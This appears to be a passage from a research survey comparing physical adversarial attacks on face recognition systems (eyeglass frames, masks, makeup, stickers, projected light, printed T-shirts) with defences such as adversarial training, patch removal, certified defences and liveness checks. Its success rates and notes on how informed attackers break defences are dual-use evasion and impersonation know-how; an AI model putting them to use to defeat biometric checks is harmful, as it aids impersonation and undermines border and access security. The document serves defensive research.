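|---|---|---|
| Unit, dodging | Each frame counts separately | The person must evade every frame |
| Unit, impersonation | One good frame per clip is enough | Each frame counts separately |
| Goal | Any wrong answer | One chosen person |
| Threshold, dodging | Strict | Lenient |
| Threshold, impersonation | None or lenient | Strict |
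| Database, when the top name wins | Large for dodging, small for impersonation | The reverse |
| Attacker's knowledge | The model's weights | Nothing about the model |
| Control | Ordinary errors count as successes | Researchers subtract them |
| Failures | Researchers drop difficult targets or wearers | Every failure counts |
| Test | Image files | Worn and photographed |

The replaced targets in the 2019 eyeglass test and the altered detector thresholds in the Illinois experiment, for example, both favoured the attack.

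Controls can change which attack looks stronger. Let $p$ be the success rate of a computed pattern and $c$ that of an ordinary covering in the same place. Among the cases where the ordinary covering fails, the computed pattern succeeds in a share of

$$\frac{p-c}{1-c}$$

assuming that it also works wherever the ordinary covering does. In image files, Kaznacheev and colleagues' forehead patch dodged FaceNet 86% of the time and ArcFace 81%, so the attack looks slightly stronger on FaceNet. But pasting on a stranger's forehead worked 68% of the time on FaceNet and 6% on ArcFace. After the correction, the patch scores 56% on FaceNet and 80% on ArcFace. The same calculation gives 96% for the Ben-Gurion makeup, with random makeup as the control.

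Excluding failed attacks can matter just as much. For example, the 33% success rate against Tencent's service covers only attacks that had already worked in image files. If, say, 60% had passed that stage, an attacker starting from scratch could expect success in only about 20% of frames.

### The main studies side by side

The table leaves out studies that show their worn results only in charts, such as those on cheek patches and eye-shadow stickers.

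| Group | Year | Stage attacked | Carrier | Attacker's knowledge | People in the physical test | Definition of success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yamada and colleagues | 2013 | Detection | Infrared goggles | The detector's features | 10 | No face found in a photograph | 100% |
| Sharif and colleagues | 2016 | Recognition | Eyeglass frames | Weights | 3 | Wrong name, or the target's name, in a photograph | Dodging 80–100%, impersonation 16–100% |
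| Lu and colleagues | 2017 | Detection | Pattern over the whole face | Weights | None | No face found in a video frame | 19 of 20 |
| Sharif and colleagues | 2019 | Recognition | Generated eyeglass frames | Weights | 3 | Wrong name, or the target's name, in a video frame | Dodging 97%, impersonation 68% |
| Komkov and Petiushko | 2019 | Recognition | Hat sticker | Weights | 10 | None set; similarity to own reference | At most 0.2 for 9 of 10 people |
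| Nguyen and colleagues | 2020 | Recognition | Projected light | Weights of a surrogate | 50 in all | Target matched in at least one frame in 30 seconds | 15 of 25 on a commercial system |
| Zolfi and colleagues | 2021 | Recognition | Fabric mask | Weights | 30 | Person not identified | 29 of 30 |
| Guetta and colleagues | 2021 | Recognition | Makeup | Weights of a surrogate | 20 | No alarm for the person | 20 of 20 |
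| Wei, Guo and Yu | 2021 | Recognition | Ready-made stickers | Scores from the target | 9 reported | Wrong name in a video frame | 82–98% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 2021 | Recognition | Eyeglass frames from a face generator | Weights of a surrogate | 1 | None set; similarity to target | 0.12–0.27 on CosFace |
| Gong and colleagues | 2023 | Recognition | Decorative mask | Weights | 10 | Target accepted in a video frame | 85% |
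| AT3D group | 2023 | Recognition and liveness check | Resin print | Weights of a surrogate | 50 attacker-target pairs | Pair passes both on a commercial device | 23 of 50 |
| Kaznacheev and colleagues | 2025 | Recognition | Forehead patch | Scores from ArcFace | 10 | Another person matched in a video frame | ArcFace 63–72%, FaceNet 92–99% |
| Leonenkova and colleagues | 2026 | Recognition | Phone screen | Weights of three surrogates | 5 | Wrong identity in a trial | 56% |
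| *Adversarial Camouflage* | 2026 | Recognition | Face paint | Weights of one of the ten models tested | 20 | Person not recognised in a photograph | 20% on average |

### Which rates are comparable

Comparisons between two methods are more reliable when one group tests both on the same people than when the success rates come from different groups. The 2019 eyeglass study tested both its own frames and the 2016 method this way, and the success rates for dodging were 97% and 67%, respectively.

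The most comparable tests from different research groups are those of the universal mask and the Ben-Gurion makeup. Both teams filmed people in a corridor, tested an ArcFace model and required matches in seven frames to identify someone. The system missed 29 of 30 people in the mask and all 20 in the makeup, but the samples were small, and the 95% confidence interval for each success rate extends down to about 83%. The system recognised makeup wearers in 1.2% of frames and mask wearers in 5.7%, but the makeup test appears to have used a stricter match threshold, which could explain the difference.

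The highest impersonation rate comes from the easiest test. Gong and colleagues reported 85% against a model whose weights they had, using a lenient threshold. The projector attack reached 60%, but it counted as a success if it worked in just one frame in 30 seconds. The AT3D group reported the lowest rate, 46%, but this is the strongest evidence of a practical attack because the wearer had to pass both recognition and a liveness check on a commercial device.

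The detection and recognition rates aren't comparable because they measure different tasks. The two detection rows aren't comparable with each other either, because one reports a test of real lamps against an older detector and the other reports a digital test against a neural network.

Wei and colleagues compare success rates across studies in their 2026 survey. They report 98–100% for 3D meshes and projected light and 31–70% for eyeglasses, and they attribute the gap to the frames' small area. The eyeglass figures match the average impersonation rates for worn frames in the 2019 study. For AT3D, a 3D-mesh attack, they give a maximum of 100%, which it reached in image files against its surrogate model. Eyeglass frames also reached 100% in image files, so the comparison doesn't show that their small area limits them.

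### Four attacks on the same five networks

Running the attacks under the same conditions removes many of these differences. *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested four attacks on five recognition networks, using one photograph of each of 100 people. One attack added faint noise to the whole picture. The other three placed strong colours on eyeglass frames, on stickers covering the cheeks and forehead, or on a face mask with a coarse 16-by-8 grid of colours.

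The team also varied what the attacker knew. The table shows the range of dodging success rates against closed-set classifiers across the five networks.

| Attack | Neither training photographs nor architecture | Training photographs | Architecture | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise over the whole picture | 40–87% | 51–92% | 81–100% | 94–100% |
| Eyeglass frames | 3–23% | 3–28% | 26–90% | 98–100% |
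| Stickers | 0–5% | 1–6% | 8–92% | 94–100% |
| Face mask | 26–30% | 32–42% | 54–83% | 99–100% |

When the attacker has full knowledge of the model and makes a pattern for a single face, every attack succeeds almost every time, so this kind of white-box test can't be used to tell which carrier is best. Differences appear when the attacker knows less or when one pattern has to work on 20 faces. With full knowledge, shared masks worked 56–91% of the time, shared frames 2–62% and shared stickers 0–61%.

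The mask's advantage may come partly from covering more of the face than the frames do, and not only from its computed colours. Tong and colleagues report no results for a plain mask. The 26–30% figure is nearly the same for all five networks, as one might expect if covering the mouth and nose caused many of the errors.

The team concludes that knowing the architecture helps an attacker much more than knowing the training photographs. But in the closed-set tests, each classifier started from a published, pretrained network. An attacker who copied the architecture would apparently have started from the same published weights, which could explain much of the benefit. A test with separately trained networks supports the conclusion better. Whole-picture noise computed on one version of FaceNet fooled a version trained on other photographs 94% of the time. The rate was only about 50% between ArcFace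 networks with the same training data but different architectures.

Impersonation was far harder when the attacker had no knowledge of the target model. Frames, stickers and masks succeeded in only 0–2% of attempts on the closed-set classifiers, compared with 50–100% when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

Tong and colleagues also conclude that recognisers that compare embeddings are more vulnerable than closed-set classifiers. When the attacker had no knowledge of the target, eyeglass frames succeeded in 79% of dodging attempts against an embedding version of VGGFace and 23% against the classifier built on it. But success meant different things in the two tests. Against the classifier, another name had to rank first, while against the embedding version, the similarity only had to fall below a threshold with a false match rate of 0.1%. The success rate is one minus accuracy, so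 it also includes any pairs that this strict threshold would have rejected without an attack. The paper doesn't report how many there were.

All these tests used image files. The team argues that a digital pattern has fewer constraints than a worn one, so the digital rate should be an upper limit on the physical rate. This is reasonable if the people and conditions stay the same, but a group that films only selected wearers can still report a higher physical rate, as probably happened with the ready-made stickers.

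### The smallest change that works

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, a benchmark from Tsinghua University, compared 15 ordinary recognisers, nine with defences and two commercial services. They altered whole image files and did not test patches. For the 15 ordinary networks, they looked for the weakest alteration that changed the answer for each pair of photographs:

$$\min\ \epsilon\quad\text{subject to}\quad C\big(A_\epsilon(x,x^r),\,x^r\big)\neq y$$

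Here $A_\epsilon$ alters photograph $x$ by at most $\epsilon$, $x^r$ is the reference photograph, $C$ is the recogniser's decision and $y$ is the correct answer. The median over all pairs measures how robust a network is. This measure avoids choosing a single attack strength, which could make every network look equally weak.

With the strongest attack, every median was below one brightness level out of 255, measured as the root mean square over the picture. The table groups the medians by what differed between the networks.

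| Networks | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Eight with the same training loss and different architectures | 0.59–0.85 | 0.39–0.55 |
| Five with the same architecture and different training losses | 0.70–0.85 | 0.49–0.71 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than the training loss. The ranges support this for dodging, but for impersonation the loss makes the larger difference. In both benchmarks, whole-picture attacks transferred best between networks with similar architectures.

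With the strongest attack, impersonation needed a smaller change than dodging on 14 of the 15 networks, although the group writes that impersonation is harder. The thresholds may partly explain this. The group chose them to give the highest accuracy on LFW, which put them at cosine similarities between 0.16 and 0.46. Higher thresholds would have made dodging easier and impersonation harder. Transferred attacks may also behave differently, since impersonation rates in *FACESEC* were very low.

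Neither ranking is a good guide to worn patterns. Printing errors like those the Carnegie Mellon group measured would hide changes of less than one level. In *FACESEC*, worn patterns also gained much less than whole-picture noise from combining several surrogates with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. The dodging rate rose by 41 to 55 percentage points for whole-picture noise, but by at most 11 points for eyeglass frames and 4 for stickers.

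### Standards for physical tests

Zheng and colleagues proposed a common testing protocol. They also identified variations in the sticker, the face and the surroundings, and simulated them while computing their forehead sticker. They report better results than competing attacks for both dodging and impersonation. Wei and colleagues list what appears to be the same method, under the name PadvFace, with a success rate of 31%. Their table doesn't give the attack's goal or the threshold, so this rate can't be ranked against others.

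Testers of liveness checks already have an international standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3. It defines measures and reporting rules but contains no results of its own. Three of its measures are useful here:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the liveness check accepts as genuine. Testers calculate it separately for each type of attack object, so good results against paper photographs can't hide poor ones against resin masks.
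- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users that the check rejects.
- The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of impersonation attacks that the whole system accepts.

The AT3D results convert easily to APCERs of 82 to 96% for the four liveness services and an IAPAR of 46% for the device tested with all 50 pairs.

A low APCER means little without the BPCER, because a check could reject every attack by rejecting everyone. The paper on the 3D-printed glasses doesn't report how often the liveness test accepted bare faces, so readers can't calculate the test's BPCER.

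The standard also has measures for a concealer, its term for someone who tries not to match their own reference. Even with the standard's measures, a rate depends on the threshold, the number of attempts and how the testers chose the wearers, so a report has to state all three.

### How visible the pattern is

Success rates don't measure whether a guard would stop the wearer. Kilany and Mahfouz define both dodging and impersonation as adding noise that people can't see, and they classify eyeglasses, masks and replayed videos as spoofing. How noticeable an attack is hardly matters under these definitions, but printed patterns are almost always visible.

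Wei and colleagues counted 69 different measures across 112 methods of concealing identity, and only three appear in more than a quarter of the methods. All 23 physical methods in their table have a privacy measure, such as a success rate, but only four have a measure of visual quality. The table lists no visual quality measure for the 2019 eyeglass study or the 2025 projector study, although both surveyed people. Wei and colleagues also criticise physical methods for not measuring whether expressions and other useful information remain readable, a gap that matters for privacy tools but much less for someone trying to get through a face recognition gate.

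Common substitutes for human judgment include the area of the pattern and its total variation. Wei and colleagues say that these underestimate how socially awkward the pattern would be to wear. For example, a plain black square on the forehead would attract more attention than a tartan scarf, even though the square has almost no total variation inside it and the scarf has a great deal.

A better test would show people the attack without telling them to look for anything, then compare how many notice it with how many notice an ordinary object of the same kind. No study in the comparison table reports such a result.

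### Repeating someone else's test

None of those studies is an independent repeat of an earlier worn test under the same conditions. Researchers rerun older methods for comparison but usually change them. Gong and colleagues used the Adversarial Mask method for impersonation and measured 77%, while Leonenkova and colleagues displayed its patterns on a phone and measured 28%. The original result was for dodging with a fabric mask, so neither figure confirms or contradicts it. Researchers also have less reason to tune a competitor's method than their own.

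The Carnegie Mellon group came closest to a replication when it retested its 2016 method in 2019. The first author had dodged recognition in at least 80% of photographs in the original study, but in the retest the method never worked for him against three of the four networks. The drop shows how much a rate can change with the test, even for the same wearer and method. It doesn't show that the original figures were wrong, because the training data and the range of head poses had changed.

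Wei and colleagues call for reproducible test set-ups, shared calibration procedures and common reporting rules. They note that no standard benchmark combines video from several angles with colour, infrared and depth cameras, and that researchers have not properly evaluated how well attacks withstand washing and wear. Nobody outside the company can repeat a test of a commercial service once the operator has replaced the model or changed its threshold.

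## Defences and how well they hold

An attacker who can get a recogniser's weights can often learn about its defences too. The Carnegie Mellon group's 2019 frames, for example, also misled a network trained to detect tampering. A defence tested only against attackers who don't know about it may therefore look much stronger than it is.

### Training on faint changes

The best-known defence is adversarial training. At each training step the developer computes an attack on the current network, then trains the network to give the right answer anyway:

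$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's weights, $y$ is the correct name, and $\epsilon$ is the most any pixel may change. In the usual version, the attack covers the whole picture and $\epsilon$ is small.

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik tested adversarial training and randomised smoothing against adversarial eyeglass frames. They used image files and a closed-set classifier for ten people, which identified 98.9% of unaltered test pictures. Adversarial training protected best when it used changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, but accuracy still fell below 40% under strong eyeglass attacks and below 70% on unaltered pictures. Randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of a picture and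 takes the most common answer, did worse, with accuracy often close to zero.

Adversarial training works against the changes it covers. Against attacks that changed each pixel in the picture by up to 4 levels, a network trained in stages with changes of up to 16 levels was right 84% of the time, while an ordinary network was right 2% of the time. But a pixel in an eyeglass frame can easily change by 100 levels, and the training does not prepare the network for changes that large. Kilany and Mahfouz describe this as a general weakness of adversarial training, which leaves networks open to kinds of attack they were not trained on.

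### Training on the worst rectangle

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik replaced the faint change with a small, strongly coloured rectangle that can appear anywhere in the picture. For each training picture, their program does the following:

1. It slides a grey rectangle across the picture in steps of five pixels and keeps the position with the highest loss. A faster version uses the gradient to choose 30 promising positions and tries only those.
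2. It computes an adversarial pattern inside the rectangle in 30 or 50 steps, changing each pixel by up to half the brightness range.
3. It trains the network to name the person correctly despite the pattern.

The rectangles covered about 10% of the picture. They don't resemble eyeglasses, but the researchers reasoned that most physical attacks cover part of the object, whatever the shape of the covering.

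They report that the method protected the classifier far better against the eyeglass attack than whole-picture training did, but they show the accuracy only in a chart. They give exact figures for square patches:

| Training | No patch | Patch covers 5% | 10% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 81% | 41% | 10% | 6% |
| Faint whole-picture changes | 94% | 48% | 34% | 24% | 19% |
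| Rectangles of 100 by 50 pixels | 99% | 99% | 98% | 81% | 24% |

Rectangle training did not reduce performance on unaltered pictures here, but whole-picture training made the network more vulnerable to the smaller patches. The test assumed an attacker who knew about the defence and had the retrained network's weights. However, each square patch had to work on many faces in random positions, which is harder than designing a pattern for one face.

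Two other groups got much worse results with the same method. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *RADAP*, tested it on a classifier for 100 people. The defended classifier identified 80% of unaltered faces, compared with 89% for an ordinary network. It identified only 3% of faces with adversarial glasses. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Active Defense*, applied the method to an embedding recogniser. Accuracy without an attack fell from 89% to 80%, and dodging still succeeded in 67 to 96% of attempts.

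The second retest may be unfair to the method, because the attack used in training took ten steps of two brightness levels and so could change a pixel by only about 20 levels. Still, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by about nine percentage points in both retests, which suggests that the original result depended on distinguishing only ten people.

### Finding the patch and covering it

Another defence removes the pattern before recognition. *RADAP* uses a second network, a segmenter, to label every pixel as patch or not patch. The system then blanks out the patch, and the recogniser works with the rest of the face.

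The recogniser therefore has to cope with missing areas. Liu, Shen and colleagues trained theirs on faces with random blob-shaped holes. With the glasses blanked out exactly, it identified 91% of faces, compared with 64% for a recogniser without this training. They trained the segmenter on adversarial patches of equally varied shapes so that it wouldn't learn to detect only rectangles.

The segmenter is itself a neural network, and an attacker who has its weights can compute a pattern that misleads both networks. To make this harder, the program divides the picture into an 8-by-8 grid. It blanks a whole cell if the segmenter marks more than 14 of the cell's 196 pixels, and otherwise leaves the cell uncovered. The attacker then has to suppress nearly all the marks in a cell to keep it visible.

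The table shows the share of faces identified correctly in the 100-person test. In the last two columns the attacker knows about the defence.

| Defence | No attack | Glasses | Glasses, informed attacker | Face mask, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| JPEG compression | 89% | 30% | 1% | 0% |
| Smoothing areas of sharp detail | 88% | 47% | 18% | 0% |
| Segment and Complete, an older patch remover | 93% | 31% | 14% | 70% |
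| *RADAP* without the grid | 94% | 91% | 16% | 5% |
| *RADAP* with the grid | 94% | 85% | 83% | 82% |

Without the grid, the defence appears to work very well only when the attacker doesn't know about it. The results for compression and smoothing are consistent with what the Illinois group found using simple filters on stop signs. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) had also found that attackers with full knowledge easily broke most defences that preprocess the image.

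The 83% may also be too favourable. To attack the segmenter, Liu, Shen and colleagues replaced its yes-or-no decision with a smooth curve. They don't describe doing the same for the grid, which also makes yes-or-no decisions, so an attack designed around the grid might do better. They also tested the defence on five embedding recognisers, but not against an informed attacker. Under the glasses attack, these recognisers still accepted 73 to 98% of genuine matches at a false match rate of 0.1%.

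These tests used image files and strongly coloured patterns. *IAP* (2025), which presents a patch meant to be invisible, notes that recent patch removers search for regions that stand out. Ordinary-looking makeup might escape them because it doesn't stand out, and if the makeup covered the whole face, blanking it out would leave nothing to recognise.

### Looking from more than one angle

A pattern computed for a frontal view may fail from the side, so a system could combine several views. In *Embodied Active Defense*, one network updates its estimate of the face after each of up to four views, and another chooses the next camera angle. The researchers trained both with patches of random noise, so the defence isn't tailored to a particular attack.

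The tests used simulated three-dimensional heads with patches covering 8% of the picture. The strongest standard attack was Face3DAdv, the glasses pattern computed on a turning head. The table gives attack success rates, so lower numbers are better for the defender. PatchZero is another defence that removes patches.

| Defence | Dodging, Face3DAdv | Dodging, informed attacker | Impersonation, informed attacker |
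|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| PatchZero | 57% | 89% | 90% |
| Segment and Complete | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Moving camera | 14% | 22% | 8% |

The informed attack on Segment and Complete did worse than the uninformed one. An attacker could use the uninformed pattern instead, so 65% is too low an estimate of the risk. The figures for the moving camera may also be too low, because the group optimised the pattern over random camera movements, since computing gradients through the whole sequence of movements needed too much memory.

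The group also tried combining random views without the trained networks. This cut the success rate of impersonation to about 4% for a simple patch attack, but Face3DAdv still succeeded 77% of the time. Averaging results from several cameras at a gate may therefore do little against a pattern designed for a range of angles. The moving camera has been tested on faces only in simulation.

### Defences with a guarantee

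All these results depend on how hard the researchers tried to break the defence. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that no patch of a given kind can change the model's answer for a particular picture. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) defines certified accuracy as the share of test pictures for which the correct answer is guaranteed, so true accuracy under attack can be higher but not lower.

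Chiang and colleagues published the first such defence against patches in 2020. A later one, PatchCleanser, works with any classifier. It uses a set of masks chosen so that, wherever a patch of the permitted size is placed, at least one mask covers it completely.

1. The program covers the picture with each mask in turn and classifies each version. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
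2. If they disagree, it takes each picture with a minority answer and adds every other mask to it. If the answer never changes, the program returns it.
3. If no minority answer passes, it returns the majority answer.

Suppose the classifier identifies the unaltered face correctly under every possible pair of masks. If an attacker adds a patch, at least one mask covers it completely. With that mask in place, the classifier identifies the face correctly, and it still does when the program adds a second mask. The classifier can give a wrong answer only when part of the patch still shows. Adding the mask that covers the patch corrects that answer, so the program rejects the wrong answer in the second round. With 36 masks, for example, the developer has to check 630 pairs for each test picture.

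PatchCleanser's guarantee holds only if the attacker uses a single patch that fits inside one mask. The classifier must also recognise the person with any two parts of the picture covered, which is difficult when the identifying detail is concentrated in one place. Saxena, Verma and Sharma (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7 to 4.8% of traffic signs with ordinary classifiers, because one mask could hide the symbol in the middle. Training a classifier on signs covered by two masks raised the figure from 4.8% to 60.0%.

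Worn patterns fit these conditions poorly. Eyeglass frames cover few pixels but stretch across the face, so a rectangular mask that hides them also hides the eyes. The universal face mask covered more than half of the recogniser's input, and two masks of that size would leave almost none of the face visible. *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023) reports that a leading certified defence for ordinary images could not keep its guarantee for rectangular patches larger than 10% of the picture.

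Liu, Shen and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on faces. It identified 63% of faces with adversarial stickers, 5% with glasses and 0.4% with a face mask. These figures are measured accuracy rather than certified accuracy. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* lists certified methods among the defences for face recognition, but the usual benchmarks for these methods use images of things other than faces. *PatchCensor* (2021), for instance, compares certified accuracy on everyday objects, traffic signs and food.

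*CrossCert* (2024) distinguishes certified recovery, which guarantees the right answer, from certified detection, which guarantees a warning whenever a patch changes the answer. Detection is the weaker guarantee, but it may suit a passport gate better because the gate can respond to a warning by sending the traveller to an officer. Detection is also easier to certify, according to *PatchCensor*, because the defence can leave out a small region at a time and still use most of the picture.

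### Cues that reveal a false face

Presentation attack detection can work without information about the pattern the attacker computed. The table lists what each cue could plausibly catch, based on how the sensors work.

| Cue | What the system checks | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Whether the surface has the shape of a face | Phone screens, large flat prints | Makeup, thin patches, shaped resin prints |
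| Texture | Printing dots, screen interference, paper edges, glare | Paper patches, printed frames, screens | Makeup, very good prints |
| Near-infrared | How the surface reflects light just beyond red | Screens, visible projections, some inks | Materials that reflect infrared as skin does |
| Thermal | Whether the surface is as warm as skin | Thick masks and resin | Makeup, projected light |
| Motion | Whether the face blinks, turns and deforms naturally | Still photographs | Anything worn by a live person, who can blink and turn when asked |

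Motion is the least useful cue here, because most of the attacks in the earlier sections leave a living face in front of the camera. Checks that combine depth and infrared are harder to pass, but the AT3D resin prints got through some commercial devices that used both.

Detectors also tend to fail on objects they haven't seen before. *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts* (2022), by Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues at Darmstadt University of Applied Sciences and the Idiap Research Institute, showed this using detectors trained on recordings of 51 people. The recordings included masks, makeup, glasses, tattoos and wigs but no printed shirts. The table gives the equal error rate, where the share of attacks missed equals the share of genuine users rejected, and the share of genuine users a detector would reject if set to catch 95% of the shirts.

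| Detector | Equal error rate | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, colour | 26% | 72% |
| Trained network, colour and depth | 26% | 63% |
| Variation in depth across 468 points on the face | 16% | 34% |
| Anomaly detector trained only on genuine faces | 22% | 43% |
| Depth variation and anomaly detector combined | 13% | 19% |

The simple depth measurement did better than the two trained networks, perhaps because it was not trained on earlier attacks and so could not overfit to them. Even the combined detector would reject nearly one genuine user in five. None of these detectors was tested against a shirt designed to defeat it.

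### The T-shirt attack and a check on position

The shirts in this study show a realistic face with no adversarial pattern. The researchers generated 100 artificial faces and printed each on a white T-shirt. Eight people wore the shirts in eight poses, which gave 1,608 pictures.

Three detectors found the face printed on the shirt more than 99% of the time on average. When a recognition system used that face, it nearly always matched the reference picture. At a false match rate of 0.1%, ArcFace accepted 98.9% of the shirts when the reference was the picture printed on the shirt, and 92.7% when it was another picture of the same artificial person. A commercial system accepted 99.6% and 96.7% in the same two cases.

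Keeping the system from using the wearer's real face is harder. On average, the detectors found it in 96 to 100% of pictures in every pose except one. When the wearer covered it with both hands, the rate fell to 8%. MTCNN and RetinaFace found every real face behind a mask, and dlib, the third detector, found 92%, although Biometric Update's *T-Shirts have become a facial recognition threat* suggests that wearing a face mask or tilting the head would also be enough to hide the real face.

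Ibsen, Ide and colleagues (2026) proposed a simple check that uses the whole picture in *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems*. One program draws a box around the person and another draws a box around each face. The check measures how far the top of the lowest face box is below the top of the person's box. If the person's box starts at pixel 60, for example, a real face might start at pixel 90 and a face on the chest at pixel 400. A large gap indicates an attack, even if the system has also found the real face.

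The check separated every attack from every genuine picture. But the genuine set had only 152 pictures of 19 people, all taken with the same camera against a white wall. With no errors among 19 people, the 95% confidence interval for the share of people wrongly rejected extends to about 18%. The researchers also chose the best threshold using the same pictures, so they still need to test it on new ones.

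The researchers didn't test the check against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker could pull the shirt up in front of his face, so they suggest combining the check with ordinary liveness detection. He could also try to hide his body from the person detector with another pattern. The program returns no score if it finds no person, so a gate would have to treat a missing score as a failure.

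The check assumes that only one person is in view, which is reasonable in a closed border gate but not on a street. It also does nothing against glasses, patches or makeup, because these sit on the wearer's real face.

### Attempt limits and human checks

A device can make an attack harder without a new detection method. If it asks for a passcode after five failed attempts and never reveals its similarity scores, an attacker can't use it to search for a pattern. Even the most efficient query attack described earlier needed 11 to 27 queries on average per success.

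Human checks could catch attacks that the software misses. According to the 2022 T-shirt paper, a gate that finds two faces might trigger human supervision, and an officer would probably notice a traveller covering his face with both hands. However, the shirt is easier to hide than a paper mask, because the wearer could keep it under a jacket until the last moment.

The officers' workload depends on the false alarm rate. If one traveller in 10,000 is an attacker, a gate using the combined depth and anomaly detector, set to catch 95% of attacks, would send about 1,850 genuine travellers to an officer for each attacker. An officer who sees that many false alarms may start waving people through.
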